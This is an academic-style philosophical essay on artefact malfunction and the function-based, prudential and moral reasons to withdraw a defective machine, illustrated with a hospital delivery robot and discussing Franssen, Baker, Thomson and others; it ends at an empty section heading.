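# Moral and instrumental reasons to withdraw a defective machine from use

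## Reasons, functions and defects

When a machine stops working properly, the people in charge of it have to decide whether to keep using it, repair it or withdraw it from use, temporarily or permanently. Two branches of philosophy bear on that decision. The philosophy of artefacts, the study of things people make for a purpose, concerns what it is for such a thing to work or fail, and what a failure means for someone who wants the job done. The ethics of risk concerns when it is wrong to expose other people to a chance of harm. A faulty machine can raise either issue without the other, because some faults make a machine bad at its job and others make it dangerous to people who have no interest in the job.

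Suppose a hospital owns a delivery robot that carries linen, meals and medicines to the wards. It finds its own way along the corridors, and its arm lifts the crate onto a shelf at the end of each trip. The gears in the arm have worn, so a lift that should take twenty seconds takes a minute. This makes deliveries late but hurts nobody. The robot also has a faulty obstacle sensor, which now and then fails to register a person in its path, so the robot doesn't stop. This fault puts people at risk but doesn't delay deliveries, and may even make them faster.

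The worn arm gives the hospital a reason to send the linen some other way, at least as long as the hospital cares when the linen arrives. The faulty sensor is a reason to keep the robot out of the corridor, and that reason seems to have very little to do with delivering linen.

### Kinds of reason

A reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something. Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts* (2006), adopts an account of this sort from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. On Dancy's account, a normative fact is the fact that other facts make a difference to what somebody should do, believe or want. For example, it is an ordinary fact that the robot's sensor misses people, and a normative fact that this counts against sending the robot down the corridor.

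Reasons can outweigh each other. If every porter is busy and a ward has run out of insulin, the slow arm still counts against using the robot, but the ward's need for insulin outweighs it. A conclusive reason is a reason, or a set of reasons, that settles what one ought to do. The philosopher Joseph Raz uses the term for cases where the balance of all the reasons favours one action; Dancy simply says of such cases that one ought to do it. In practice, it is easy to mistake a reason for a conclusive one. People go from "this machine has a fault" to "so it has to stop", but that follows only if no weightier reason favours using the machine.

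Franssen also distinguishes the reasons people have from what their beliefs justify them in doing. Suppose a man goes to the station to meet a friend, not knowing that the friend has missed the train. Given the facts, he has no reason to go, but he is justified in going. The day before anyone notices the sensor fault, the hospital already has a reason to keep the robot in its bay, but it is justified in sending the robot out.

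Reasons not to use a machine can be function-based, prudential or moral. A function-based reason is an instrumental reason not to use a machine for its job, because it will not do that job properly. This reason holds for those who want the job done, and Franssen makes it part of the meaning of "malfunctioning". A prudential reason rests on the user's own safety or interests. For example, the hospital wants to avoid paying compensation, and the porter who loads the crates wants to avoid injuring his fingers in a failing arm. A moral reason, in the sense that matters for defective machines, rests on what the user owes to other people, and it holds whatever the user wants. These people are mostly third parties, whom the machine can affect but who are neither its users nor its makers, such as a visitor walking to the lift.

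Franssen uses only two grounds for action, rational and moral, and counts both function-based and prudential reasons as rational. His example of a conflict between the two grounds is a self-interested man on a sinking ship, who rationally ought to secure a place in the lifeboats at all costs but may admit that he morally ought to let the women and children go first. This conflict is between prudence and morality and doesn't involve a broken tool. For machines, it is useful to separate function-based reasons from prudential ones, because a hospital that withdraws its robot for fear of a lawsuit is acting out of prudence, not because the linen arrives late or for the visitor's sake.

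One way to tell these kinds of reason apart is to imagine different circumstances and check which reasons remain. If the hospital no longer cared about deliveries, the function-based reason would disappear. If, in addition, no court would hold the hospital liable and nothing could damage its reputation, most of the prudential reason would disappear too. The robot could still break the visitor's ankle, and any reason that remains against running it among visitors is a moral one.

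### Instrumental in structure, moral in source

The word "instrumental" causes trouble at this point, because it can describe two different features of a reason.

A reason can be instrumental in structure, meaning that it favours an action as a means to a further end. Pressing a robot's stop button, for example, is worth doing only because it keeps the robot from injuring a visitor. Nearly every reason to stop a machine is instrumental in this sense, including reasons that concern other people's safety.

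It can instead describe the reason's source, which is whatever gives the agent reason to pursue the end. If the hospital should use a different robot because it wants the linen upstairs by noon, the source is that want, and without it the reason disappears. If the hospital should stop the robot because the robot is about to hit someone, the source is what the hospital owes that person. The hospital very likely also wants its visitors unhurt, so stopping the robot serves one of its wants too. But a callous hospital that ignored this moral reason would still have it.

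So stopping the robot to protect a passer-by is instrumental in structure and moral in source. Structure can't separate moral reasons from instrumental ones, because the same act of pressing the button would fall on both sides. A more useful distinction is by source, between reasons that depend on what the user wants and reasons that do not. A related, older dispute is about whether the value of a means is a form of value at all. Franssen reports that Dancy, following W. D. Ross, thinks it is not, while Georg Henrik von Wright made instrumental value a cornerstone of his classification. The hospital can leave that dispute open, since both sides can agree that the visitor's safety is more than something the hospital happens to want.

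### Function

There is a function-based reason to withdraw a machine only if the machine has a function that it fails to perform. *Technological Understanding* (2025) follows the philosopher Peter Kroes in giving the function of a technical artefact two sides: human intentions, which determine what the artefact is for, and its material structure, which enables it to do that. On Kroes's view, both designers and users can supply the intentions. If a porter parks the robot, switched off, in a doorway to hold the fire door open, some philosophers would say that it has a "use function" as a doorstop as well as the "design function" that its makers gave it. Defects should be judged against the design function, since a robot is not faulty merely because it makes a poor doorstop.

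An explanation of how a machine carries out its function, such as how a motor and gears move an arm that shifts a crate, is descriptive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, the issue becomes normative when someone has a goal that the device could realise and people use the description to argue about what to do.

Parts of machines have functions too. The sensor's function is to detect whatever is in the way. It is harder to say whether the whole robot's function is to deliver linen or to deliver linen without hitting anybody, and philosophers disagree about whether a harmful side effect counts as a malfunction. On either view, the sensor fails to perform its own function.

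### What a malfunction is

No definition of malfunction is generally accepted. In *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, a September 2025 workshop paper, Toyoshima and Jansen report that there is no broad agreement on how to analyse functions, and that there are now so many accounts of malfunctioning that even a general overview is difficult. They start from a formula general enough for most parties to accept: a material artefact is malfunctioning if and only if it has some function and does not perform that function in the way it should. The disagreements are about what the formula leaves open, above all what it is to have a function and what determines how the artefact should perform it.

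One dispute is over whether functions are dispositions. A disposition is a property that shows itself in the right circumstances, as a glass's fragility does when the glass is struck. Basic Formal Ontology, a standard scheme of categories for organising scientific data, treats a machine's function as a disposition that depends on its physical make-up. But then a machine that breaks down loses the disposition and the function with it, so it has no function left to fail to perform, and broken machines would be impossible. Jansen concluded in earlier work that functions are not dispositions. In the 2025 paper, Toyoshima and Jansen do ground functions in dispositions, but they derive what an artefact should do from people's intentions. Roughly, an artefact malfunctions when someone intends to use it for the purpose for which its maker produced it, and it does not do what they intend. They leave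 for later work machines that have lost their capability altogether but that someone could still mend, which make up a large share of broken machines.

Jansen's earlier work also contains a distinction that is more useful to the hospital than either theory. A machine *has a malfunction* when it would not do its job if called on. It *is malfunctioning* when the occasion has come and it is not doing it. His example is a car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug, which has a malfunction all night in the garage and is malfunctioning only when someone turns the key. The robot in its charging bay at three in the morning has a malfunction in its sensor, though there is nobody for it to miss. Reasons to withdraw a machine had better attach to the standing condition, because by the time the sensor is malfunctioning there is a person in front of the robot. (An intermittent fault fits Jansen's wording a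 little awkwardly, since the sensor would do its job most of the time.)

Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, gives a definition of the event rather than the condition. Something is a malfunction of an artefact if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a failure of the artefact to perform its intended function, where performing that function is physically possible.
2. It occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artefact for that function, under the conditions for which its makers designed it.

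The clause about physical possibility excludes perpetual motion machines and protective amulets, which could never have done what their makers intended. The second condition excludes failures caused by the user or the surroundings. By this definition, the sensor malfunctions whenever the robot fails to detect someone after being sent out correctly along an ordinary corridor.

The arm is a less clear case. It gets the crate onto the shelf, so it performs its function if that function is to lift crates, but not if it is to lift them within half a minute. Baker's conditions contain no rule for choosing between these descriptions. The philosopher Jesse Hughes has a definition that handles this case better. On his view, an artefact malfunctions when it cannot perform as well as normal copies of the same type. A normal copy has the features that the type needs to work in the expected way, even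 if the average copy lacks them. A normal carpenter's hammer, for instance, has a handle roughly at right angles to its head, and a head that can strike things without cracking or coming loose. If all five of a hospital's robots have worn arms, then all five are malfunctioning, even though none is slower than the rest.

Hughes's comparison also matters for intermittent faults. A single failure shows that a copy is malfunctioning if normal copies always succeed. But when normal copies occasionally fail too, no finite run of failures proves a malfunction, though a longer run makes one more probable. Suppose a normal sensor misses one person in ten thousand, and the hospital's robot misses three of the two hundred people it meets in a morning. Those misses would not prove that its sensor is malfunctioning, because a normal sensor would do as badly about once in 750,000 such mornings.

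Baker and Hughes together give the hospital the definition it needs. A malfunction is an individual machine's failure to do what its design specifies when people use it properly. If the design specifies twenty seconds for a lift, both the worn arm and the sensor are malfunctions.

Engineers use different distinctions. *Ontological analysis of malfunctions* (Compagno and Borgo, 2024) describes how Del Frate sorted numerous engineering definitions of failure into three groups. In function-based failure, the item can no longer perform a required function. In specification-based failure, it can no longer perform as specified, provided that it has been operated in the environment it was designed for. Material-based failure is a permanent change in the item's shape or material that either puts it outside its specification or makes that substantially more likely. Del Frate's example is a trailer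 barrel for hauling chemicals that has a small crack near the top. The barrel is out of specification but may well go on carrying chemicals. The robot's arm is in much the same state. Many engineers also use "failure" for the event and "fault" for the state that follows it, which is close to Jansen's distinction, but Compagno and Borgo note that others reverse the two terms.

### What is not a malfunction

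Suppose the robot stands motionless outside the pharmacy because nobody charged it overnight. It is not malfunctioning. Baker gives the example of a car that has run out of petrol, and Franssen that of a disposable lighter whose reservoir is empty: everyone understood from the start that the gas would run out, and so it is the circumstances that have failed and not the lighter. (A battery that no longer takes a charge is another matter.)

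If a porter loads a machine with twice the permitted weight and its arm stalls, the porter has misused it. Franssen takes the idea of a use plan from Wybo Houkes and colleagues. A use plan consists of the operations that lead to the result for which the artefact exists, together with the circumstances and skills they require. A clinical thermometer is useless for checking an oven, but that doesn't make it defective. The boundary between misuse and malfunction can depend on the user's skill. In Franssen's example, a computer with a virus is malfunctioning for someone who can only run the software that came with it, but reliable for someone who knows how to remove the virus.

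Toyoshima and Jansen's definition has no condition like Baker's second, and they apply it to a pot that fails to hold liquid because someone is gripping the handle badly. This seems a real weakness, because a definition that doesn't distinguish misuse from a fault in the machine is little help to someone choosing a remedy. The remedy for an overloaded robot is to train the porter, whereas a robot with a worn arm has to be repaired or withdrawn.

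A machine can also perform poorly without malfunctioning. A cheaper robot whose arm takes a minute per lift when new, as advertised, is a poor robot in good working order. Franssen points out that to call a thing poor one has to know of better ones, or at least be able to say how it could be better, and he concedes that the line between poor and malfunctioning is vague. A blunt knife, an example that Toyoshima and Jansen borrow from the philosopher Amrei Bahr, still cuts, but badly. Whether one calls it poor or malfunctioning depends on how sharp one thinks its design requires it to be.

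Finally, a machine can be dangerous without being defective. The robot is heavy, and if a child runs out a few centimetres in front of it while it is moving, it will hit the child however good its sensor is, because no brake can stop it in that distance. The hospital may have reasons to reduce this danger, for example by running the robot only at night, but those reasons don't come from a defect. The worn arm is the opposite case, a defect that poses no danger.

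### Types and their copies

These definitions concern particular machines, but a design can also be faulty. Franssen distinguishes three levels. A kind is an artefact identified by its function alone, such as a car, a knife or a delivery robot. A type is a particular design as manufactured, such as the Volkswagen Golf built at Wolfsburg in a certain week of 1996. A token, or copy, is an individual artefact, such as the neighbour's Golf or the robot outside the pharmacy.

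He argues that types can be good or poor but hardly ever malfunctioning. By malfunction he means, at this point, complete inability to do the job. On his account, something that cannot pull corks is a malfunctioning corkscrew only if its design still makes it a corkscrew. Otherwise one could call a sugar cube a malfunctioning aeroplane because it cannot fly. If no copy of a type had ever worked, it is difficult to see how anyone could still identify the type as a corkscrew and sell it as one. Usually the type is sound and a single copy has a missing or misshapen part.

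Others have criticised and refined this requirement. Jespersen and Carrara (2013), in *A New Logic of Technical Malfunction*, argue that whether a malfunctioning corkscrew is a corkscrew depends on how one reads the word "malfunctioning". It is a corkscrew if the word works like "rusty", but not if it works like "fake". Franssen needs the "rusty" reading, as does anyone who complains that their robot is broken.

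His argument about types is weaker than it first appears. He grants that many early jet engines exploded or collapsed within seconds of ignition but were still jet engines, so a type can apparently belong to its kind before any copy of it works. The argument also covers only complete failure, whereas most bad designs do their job but also do something else. Baker lists defective design among the sources of malfunction, and her example is the Ford Pinto, a car that took people to work but whose petrol tank could explode on impact. Other writers refer explicitly to "type-malfunction", Ulrich Krohs's term.

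Part of this dispute is about the word "defect", which here covers both design flaws and malfunctions. A design flaw is a fault in every copy built as designed, while a malfunction is a particular copy's failure to meet its design. Hughes's comparison with a normal copy is useful for worn gears, but it cannot be relied on to reveal a design flaw, because a copy built exactly to a bad design may match the normal copy in every respect.

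This distinction is harder to apply to software. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that software, considered as a type, cannot fail to do what it should in the way a drill can, because its design rules out such failure. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reconstruct a related view that every software failure not caused by hardware is a design error, which would give software engineers wider responsibilities than the makers of other things. They show that the argument rests on two presuppositions about what software is and what its creators do, one of which they call "complete control".

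The answer matters to the hospital for practical reasons. Its robot's sensor may be missing people because the lens is scratched, or because the detection program cannot distinguish a white coat from a white wall. Either fault has the same effect on the person in the white coat. But a scratched lens is a malfunction, and the hospital can use its spare robot of the same model while someone replaces the lens. If the program is at fault, the spare has the same defect, and so does every other robot of that model the maker has sold.

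## The function-based reason not to use a malfunctioning machine

Franssen arrives at his account of malfunctioning machines by way of good ones. On Dancy's view of normative facts, to call a violin good is to make a rather vague normative claim. The violin's features warrant some positive attitude, such as admiring it or protecting it, but they give nobody a reason to do anything in particular. With a good drill it is obvious what the features favour, namely using it. Even so, "this is a good drill" can't mean that everyone has a reason to use the drill, since most people have nothing to drill. So Franssen adds a condition about what the user wants. If K stands for a kind of artefact, and K-ing for the activity it serves, his two main formulas come to this:

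- x is a good K if x has features that give a person who wants the result of K-ing a reason to use x for that purpose.
- x is a malfunctioning K if x has features that give such a person a reason not to use x for that purpose.

People who pick up a drill usually want a hole and would gladly skip the drilling, so they value the drill as a means. Nobody uses a gear the way they use a hammer, so for machine parts Franssen suggests speaking of a reason to install them rather than to use them. The technician would then have a reason not to leave the gears in the hospital robot's arm, because they are worn.

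### The burnt-out iron

Whether a malfunction is a reason not to use a thing depends on what the user wants to do with it. Franssen's example is a burnt-out iron, which its owner may want to use as a paperweight. It works well as a paperweight, and in one way better than a working iron would, since nobody will need to take it off the papers to do the ironing. So the burnt-out element counts against ironing with the iron but not against using it.

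Franssen then concludes that he can leave the user's wish out of the formula, as long as the formula covers only the use for which the artefact exists. A malfunctioning iron is then one whose features give a person a reason not to use it for ironing. This shorter formula states no condition, but the words "for ironing" seem to imply the user's wish. An actor who pushes a cold iron across a shirt on stage doesn't want the shirt ironed, so he isn't using the iron for ironing in the relevant sense and has no reason to look for a better one.

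Both versions are also rather broad. Jesse Hughes notes that people have a reason not to drive a car that pollutes too much, so the car counts as malfunctioning in Franssen's sense. But the car still gets its owner to work, so this reason is not function-based.

Under Franssen's formula for things that are not Ks and could not serve as one, a person likewise has a reason not to use them for K-ing. Someone who wants to fly to Dublin therefore has the same sort of reason not to rely on a broken aeroplane as not to rely on a sugar cube. The aeroplane differs in its design history, which bears on what people may believe about it. On Franssen's analysis, calling something a K without mentioning its condition points to a reason to believe that it would do the job. A porter who sees a delivery robot has grounds to expect it to make deliveries, but has no such grounds with a laundry basket. If the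 robot is broken, the reason not to use it is that it can't make deliveries, and its design history explains why the porter needs to be told.

### Skills, circumstances and jobs

A good car gives an adult who needs groceries a reason to drive to the supermarket, but it gives a twelve-year-old no reason to drive to school. She has a reason not to, even though nothing is wrong with the car. Franssen handles such cases by including the use plan in his formula for a good K, which requires that the user know the plan and that her abilities and the circumstances match it. He tacitly assumes the same conditions when he discusses malfunctions.

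Franssen, in *The Goodness and Kindhood of Artefacts* (2013), concedes that this may be too strict. A person might have the right abilities without realising it, and on some theories of reasons she would then have a reason to use the thing without knowing it. He also says his notion of a use plan is narrower than that of Houkes and colleagues. Theirs is a plan for reaching a goal, which may involve several artefacts or none, and the instructions for any one artefact are only part of it. The wider notion is useful to the hospital. Its plan for getting linen upstairs includes a loading time, a lift and a nurse who empties the crate, so if the robot's arm is slow, the hospital can load the crate earlier and keep the robot.

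Reasons of this kind also vary with the job and the person. Wear that counts against a saw in a joiner's workshop can count in its favour on a building site. Cutting the gypsum blocks used for interior walls ruins a saw, so Franssen recommends cutting them with a worn or cheap saw rather than a new and expensive one, though someone who could afford a new saw every day would disagree.

### Two jammed guns

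Franssen thinks that even when a machine has failed completely and the user does want the job done, the user usually lacks a conclusive reason not to use it. Jack, who intends to rob a bank, may still expect to get the money by waving his jammed gun around. Jill, who wants to kill her boss, might point hers at him and see whether he dies of fright, though Franssen advises her to have another method ready. Only somebody who definitely wants to fire a bullet has a conclusive reason not to use a jammed gun.

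One could object that firing bullets is the gun's only function. In that case, as Franssen points out, Jack and Jill are not using their guns for their function, and their cases resemble that of the iron on the papers. On either view, the function-based reason not to use the jammed gun is limited. If the gun's function includes frightening people, the gun can still perform part of its function. If its only function is firing bullets, the jam is a conclusive reason not to use it for that, but Jack never intended to fire it.

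Unlike a jam, most faults don't stop a machine completely. The robot's arm still lifts the crate, but forty seconds late. Whether that delay is reason enough to stop using the robot depends on how busy the porters are.

### Against use, or no reason for it

In Franssen's formula, a malfunction is a reason not to use the machine. A critic could say that it only removes the reason to use it. Suppose a woman wants a hole in her wall and picks up a drill with a dead motor. Pressing the trigger is pointless but does no harm, so she doesn't have much of a reason not to press it. If instead the bit is so loose that it wanders and tears the plaster, she plainly has a reason not to use the drill.

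The critic can draw support from work on how reasons for ends give rise to reasons for means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), philosophers often hold that a reason to pursue an end gives us a reason to take the means to it. A broken drill is not a means to making a hole, so a reason to make the hole gives us no reason to use the drill. The entry also has an example that explains why such cases can look like cases of reasons against. A doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which is enough to relieve the pain. Drug 2 would first neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it into a third drug, which would also relieve the pain. Any drawback of giving Drug 2, however small, is enough to decide against it, which suggests that the doctor had no reason to give it in the first place, rather than a reason that the drawback outweighs. Likewise,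 the loss of one second is enough to decide against using a broken drill.

Intermittent faults are harder for Franssen to account for. If the drill starts one time in five, and the woman loses nothing by trying it, she has some reason to try it and apparently none against. The entry discusses a comparable case, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate. He ought to review a book and must accept the commission to do so, but if he accepts, he is very unlikely to write the review. He may have less reason to accept than a reliable colleague would have. Similarly, the woman has less reason to use an unreliable drill than a sound one, but that alone doesn't give her a reason not to use it.

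Franssen's formula holds if one reads it as a comparison. People who want a hole need only one way of making it, and using a bad drill takes time they could spend using a good one. So a malfunction gives a reason against using the machine whenever trying it has some drawback or something better is available. At least one of these conditions nearly always holds for a hospital with wards to supply. The type of reason also depends on what would be harmed. Torn plaster spoils the job itself, so it gives a function-based reason. If the loose bit might fly into the woman's own eye, her reason is prudential, and she has it whether or not she cares about the wall.

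### Wicked ends

Under the 2006 formula, Jill has a reason to use her gun if it works and she wants her boss dead. Many people will want to deny that she has any reason to use it.

Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, observes that one ought not to take the means to one's ends when the means are wicked or crazy, although it is natural to think that one ought to take the means to one's ends. So nobody needs to hold that Jill *ought* to shoot. It is harder to say whether she has some reason to shoot, which other reasons then outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder case, in which someone has reason to improve a college's policy but can do so only by killing an old don who vetoes every change. Some philosophers do not accept that this person has any reason to kill the don. Raz and Mark Schroeder reply that it merely sounds odd to mention a reason when the reasons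 on the other side vastly outweigh it. But the reformer, unlike Jill, has a decent end, and the reason to pursue that end might also be a reason to take a terrible means to it.

In his later work, Franssen adds the condition that an artefact's qualities give someone a reason to use it only in light of that person's *reasonable* goals, which excludes Jill. Her gun can still be a good gun, because it would give a sport shooter a reason to use it, but it gives Jill none. A jammed gun then presumably gives her no function-based reason to fetch another, though it is hard to deny that by her own standards she should. The condition also introduces a standard that isn't set by what the user wants. The hospital's wish for clean linen by noon easily meets that standard, which is why the problem rarely shows up with machines that do ordinary jobs.

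### Reasons or mere coherence

Some philosophers doubt that wanting a thing ever gives a reason to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what a person has reason to do from what would make her attitudes and actions cohere, since "rational" can refer to either. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her contains gin, but it contains petrol. If she mixes the petrol with tonic, she acts coherently, but on an objective view of reasons she has no reason to do it.

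Theories of reasons disagree about where ends come from. On a desire-based theory, a person has reason to do whatever would best satisfy her strongest intrinsic desires. A value-based theory holds that her reasons depend on what is worth achieving, so a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war has no reason to press the button. Franssen's 2006 formula reads like a desire-based theory, but his reasonableness condition moves it towards a value-based one.

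A more radical proposal is that means and ends are only a matter of coherence. Suppose a politician intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If that intention and belief together meant that he ought to intend the killing, his own ambition could make murder obligatory. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. John Broome and others avoid it by applying the requirement of coherence to the whole combination of intentions and beliefs. The politician must intend the killing, give up the belief or give up the intention to stay in power, and the requirement does not favour the first option. Now suppose the hospital intends the linen to arrive by noon and believes this will happen only if it decides to use a different robot, but refuses to decide that. It can restore coherence by deciding to change robots, by giving up the noon deadline, or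 by revising its belief, say after timing the lifts and finding the arm faster than it had thought.

*A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* instead treats instrumental rationality as a standard of correctness rather than an instruction. If someone's end requires giving a woman cyanide, giving it is correct by that standard, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to give it. The same could be said of Jill's fetching a second gun.

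It is also unclear why anyone should be coherent. Michael Bratman answers that coherence is part of governing oneself, which people have reason to do. Raz denies that there is always a reason to be coherent. He thinks incoherence shows that a person's rational capacities are malfunctioning, which is usually bad, but someone who can't give up the intention to kill his boss has no reason to pursue it efficiently. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz argued in 2005 that instrumental rationality is a myth, and his objections proved to be special cases of wider doubts about whether coherence has any authority.

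Coherence can't fully explain the reason to stop using a defective machine, because coherence concerns the user's beliefs, not the machine's condition. A hospital that has never noticed its robot's slow arm is coherent in sending the robot out with the linen. But the arm is already making the linen late, which is a reason to send the linen some other way, and the hospital will recognise that reason when it finds out. A value-based theory can explain this without assuming that the hospital's wishes are enough to give it reasons, because clean sheets on the ward are worth having and the robot is a poor way of getting them there. The dispute over whether wishes are enough matters most when the end is wicked or pointless. On any of these views, though, the hospital can escape the pressure to replace the robot by dropping its aim, at least if it has no independent reason to keep that aim.

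### Functions as institutions

Scheele (2006), in *Social Norms in Artefact Use*, thinks that the proper use of a machine depends on social factors as well as on the user's wishes and the machine's capacities. People can use an electric drill to make holes or to hold down papers, and both uses may be rational. Only making holes is the drill's proper function, and on Scheele's account this is partly because a community of users accepts and enforces that use. He calls a stable, socially enforced pattern of action an institution. If everyone began using drills as paperweights, that would in time become their proper function, whatever the designers had intended.

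The idea comes from Raz's exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. When an officer orders a soldier to take a civilian's van, the soldier isn't supposed to weigh the order against the owner's convenience, because the order removes that consideration from the decision. Scheele thinks that proper functions work in a similar way but less strictly. They give people an "institutional reason" to do a job in the standard way, but they don't forbid other uses, and people often admire inventive ones. They also affect who can be blamed when something goes wrong. A man whose car won't start can blame the manufacturer or the mechanic, but if he falls off a swivel chair he was standing on, he can blame only himself.

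Scheele says very little about malfunction. Normally, the institution is a reason to use the artefact for its proper function, but if the artefact malfunctions and people know it, the malfunction defeats that reason. This is the critic's position in the dispute about the dead drill, since defeating a reason to use something does not by itself supply a reason against using it. On Scheele's account it also matters whether people know about the malfunction, whereas Franssen appeals to the facts. Until someone notices the robot's slow arm, the institutional reason to use the robot is intact, although it is already a poor way to move linen.

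Scheele's account, unlike Franssen's formulas, explains why it matters whether a user kept to the proper function when a machine failed. This seems to imply that a hospital that knowingly keeps using a faulty machine has a weaker complaint against the manufacturer, though Scheele doesn't draw that conclusion. The account is less convincing as a rival explanation of where the reason not to use a malfunctioning machine comes from. In his own example, somebody wants a hole in a wall, and without that wish the institution of drilling gives nobody a reason to pick up a drill.

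### What a machine ought to do

People also speak as though norms applied to the machine itself, as when they say that the arm *ought* to lift the crate in twenty seconds. Franssen says this is a category mistake if taken literally, because artefacts don't act for reasons. He interprets the speaker as meaning that she is justified in expecting the lift to take twenty seconds, either because the evidence supports it or because somebody promised it.

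*How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted* (Vaesen, 2006) argues that statements about what artefacts ought to do can't be reduced so easily. A driver who has left her lights on all day may say that her car ought to start while fully expecting that it won't. A very old car that no longer starts is also malfunctioning, but its designer did nothing wrong, since nobody has ever built a car that lasts for ever. These are good counterexamples to the idea that such statements only report predictions or criticise designers. They are weaker objections to Franssen's formula for malfunction, because the owner of the old car still has a reason not to rely on it to get to work.

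Judith Jarvis Thomson went much further in *Normativity* (2008). Richard Holton, who organised a conference on the book, summed up her view for MIT News as the claim that a thing ought to do whatever it needs to do to avoid being defective. A toaster that doesn't toast is defective, and so is an umbrella that lets the rain in. Thomson thought the same holds for human beings. Her view relies on "goodness-fixing" kinds. Davis (2016) explains that a kind is goodness-fixing if nobody can grasp the concept without also grasping what makes instances of it better or worse. Davis reports that Michael Smith, following Thomson, gives "toaster", "burglar" and "tennis player" as examples. On this view, the robot's arm ought to lift faster because it is defective otherwise, and the manager ought to act on the fault if not doing so would make her defective as a human being.

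At the conference, the philosopher Gideon Rosen raised the case of a warning light for a car's ignition system. If the system is faulty, the light ought to be on, and it is defective if it stays off. In another sense, the light ought not to be on, because the system ought not to be faulty. Rosen concluded that there is more to "ought" than Thomson allowed.

R. Jay Wallace's deeper objection is that the "ought" that matters when people decide what to do is suited to deliberation and advice, so it applies only to agents, creatures that can think and act and whose attitudes and actions we can assess in terms of reasons. It makes sense to advise the hospital's manager about the robot, but not to advise the robot itself. Other philosophers draw a similar contrast using deliberately silly rules. In an example from McPherson and Plunkett (2024), Jacob writes rules for anyone who enters his treehouse,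 and many people feel a difference between what a visitor should do by those rules and what she "really and truly" should do. McPherson and Plunkett add that some careful philosophers, including Philippa Foot, doubt that this difference is clear.

Another of Wallace's examples is a slight itch near his left ear, which gives him a reason to scratch, though he would hardly be a defective human being if he left it alone. Thomson answered that such facts support a weaker "should", but Wallace finds this implausible if even the weaker "should" is tied to being defective. Function-based reasons are very often like the itch. Forty lost seconds are a reason to use another robot, but a manager who sends the slow one anyway is not thereby a bad manager, let alone a defective human being. Thomson's standard explains what is wrong with the arm, but not who has a reason to do something about it or how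 strong that reason is. Franssen's formula at least identifies the person with the reason as someone who wants what the arm is for.

### Indifferent users and bystanders

That same feature limits when a function-based reason applies. Suppose a film crew borrows the robot to move around in the background of a scene with an empty crate. The crew doesn't care how long a lift takes, so the worn arm gives them no reason to ask for another robot.

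The patients waiting for clean sheets may well have a complaint about the delay, but it rests on the care the hospital owes them and would be the same if a porter had forgotten the crate. A visitor walking to the lift has no complaint about the linen. If the hospital withdraws the robot because of its slow arm, she will be safer, but only by luck, and the danger will return as soon as a technician replaces the gears and sends the robot back out with its obstacle sensor still faulty.

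The sensor has a function of its own, so its malfunction gives a function-based reason to anyone who wants the robot to detect people. A hospital that cares only about speed doesn't want that. The visitor does, but the robot isn't hers to use or stop using. If the hospital has a reason to stop the robot for her sake, it must come from something other than the robot's job, and Franssen denies that malfunction has any general connection with such reasons.

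## Whether malfunction itself gives a moral reason

Franssen argues for this denial in a few lines near the end of his 2006 paper. With the steps written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To call a machine "malfunctioning" is, in part, to say that people who want its job done have a reason not to use it for that job.
2. If a malfunction also gave people a moral reason not to use the machine, the obvious ground would be the danger to others.
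3. Nothing in the meaning of "malfunctioning" guarantees such a danger. Nobody can know, just from hearing that a machine malfunctions, that it puts bystanders at greater risk than a working one would.
4. So a malfunction, simply as a malfunction, gives nobody a moral reason not to use the machine.

Franssen also makes the converse point that one ought not to kill one's neighbour, regardless of the quality of the knife.

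Franssen still accepts that people ought not to use artefacts in ways that risk injuring others or damaging their property. He thinks users and designers share this responsibility, and that designers should warn users in the instructions about hazardous uses. But he derives these duties from the ordinary morality of action, which applies to throwing stones as well as running robots. A particular malfunction can therefore give a very strong moral reason to stop a machine. He claims that this reason comes from the danger, and that calling a machine "malfunctioning" does not imply that it is dangerous.

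The second step, which Franssen leaves mostly implicit, is the weakest. He offers danger as one example of what might ground a moral reason, but a malfunction could wrong people in other ways. He mentions one himself, since he thinks a maker's predictions about a product have the force of a promise to the buyer. If the hospital's delivery robot has a slow arm, the maker may have broken its word. That would give the hospital a complaint against the maker, but no moral reason to keep the robot away from visitors. Systems that make decisions about people are a harder case for him.

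### Broken and harmless, working and deadly

Some machines malfunction without exposing other people to a risk they would not otherwise face, some expose people to such a risk while working properly, and others do both or neither.

| | Adds to the risk to other people | Adds no risk to other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Malfunctioning** | A car with failing brakes; a cluster submunition that lies live in a field | A burnt-out iron; a landmine that can no longer explode |
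| **Working properly** | A sharp knife in a murderer's hand | A sharp knife in a cook's hand |

The burnt-out iron gives its owner a reason to iron with something else, but it doesn't affect his neighbours. The failing brakes give the driver a function-based reason not to take the car, a prudential reason because she might die, and a moral reason because she might kill a pedestrian. The knife is in the same condition in both cells of the bottom row.

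The two weapons are more instructive because both faults can be described as a failure to explode. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs, called submunitions, which are supposed to explode when they land. One that fails to explode can stay live for years, until a plough or a child sets it off. But a landmine whose detonator has corroded away does not harm the person who steps on it.

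Franssen's third step compares a malfunctioning machine with a working one, and by that comparison the dead mine is an improvement. The submunition is harder to judge, because its failure spares people who were in the field during the attack but endangers people who come later. A working one would have exploded at once, killing or injuring anybody nearby, and posed no danger afterwards. If the field was empty during the attack, all the danger comes from the malfunction.

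So a malfunction is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger to others. But the table doesn't show how often the two go together. Malfunctions could generally be dangerous even if the word "malfunction" doesn't imply danger, just as smoking causes cancer although the word "smoking" doesn't imply it. Engineers have studied how often machine failures are dangerous, at least for equipment that people rely on for safety.

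### Safe and dangerous failures

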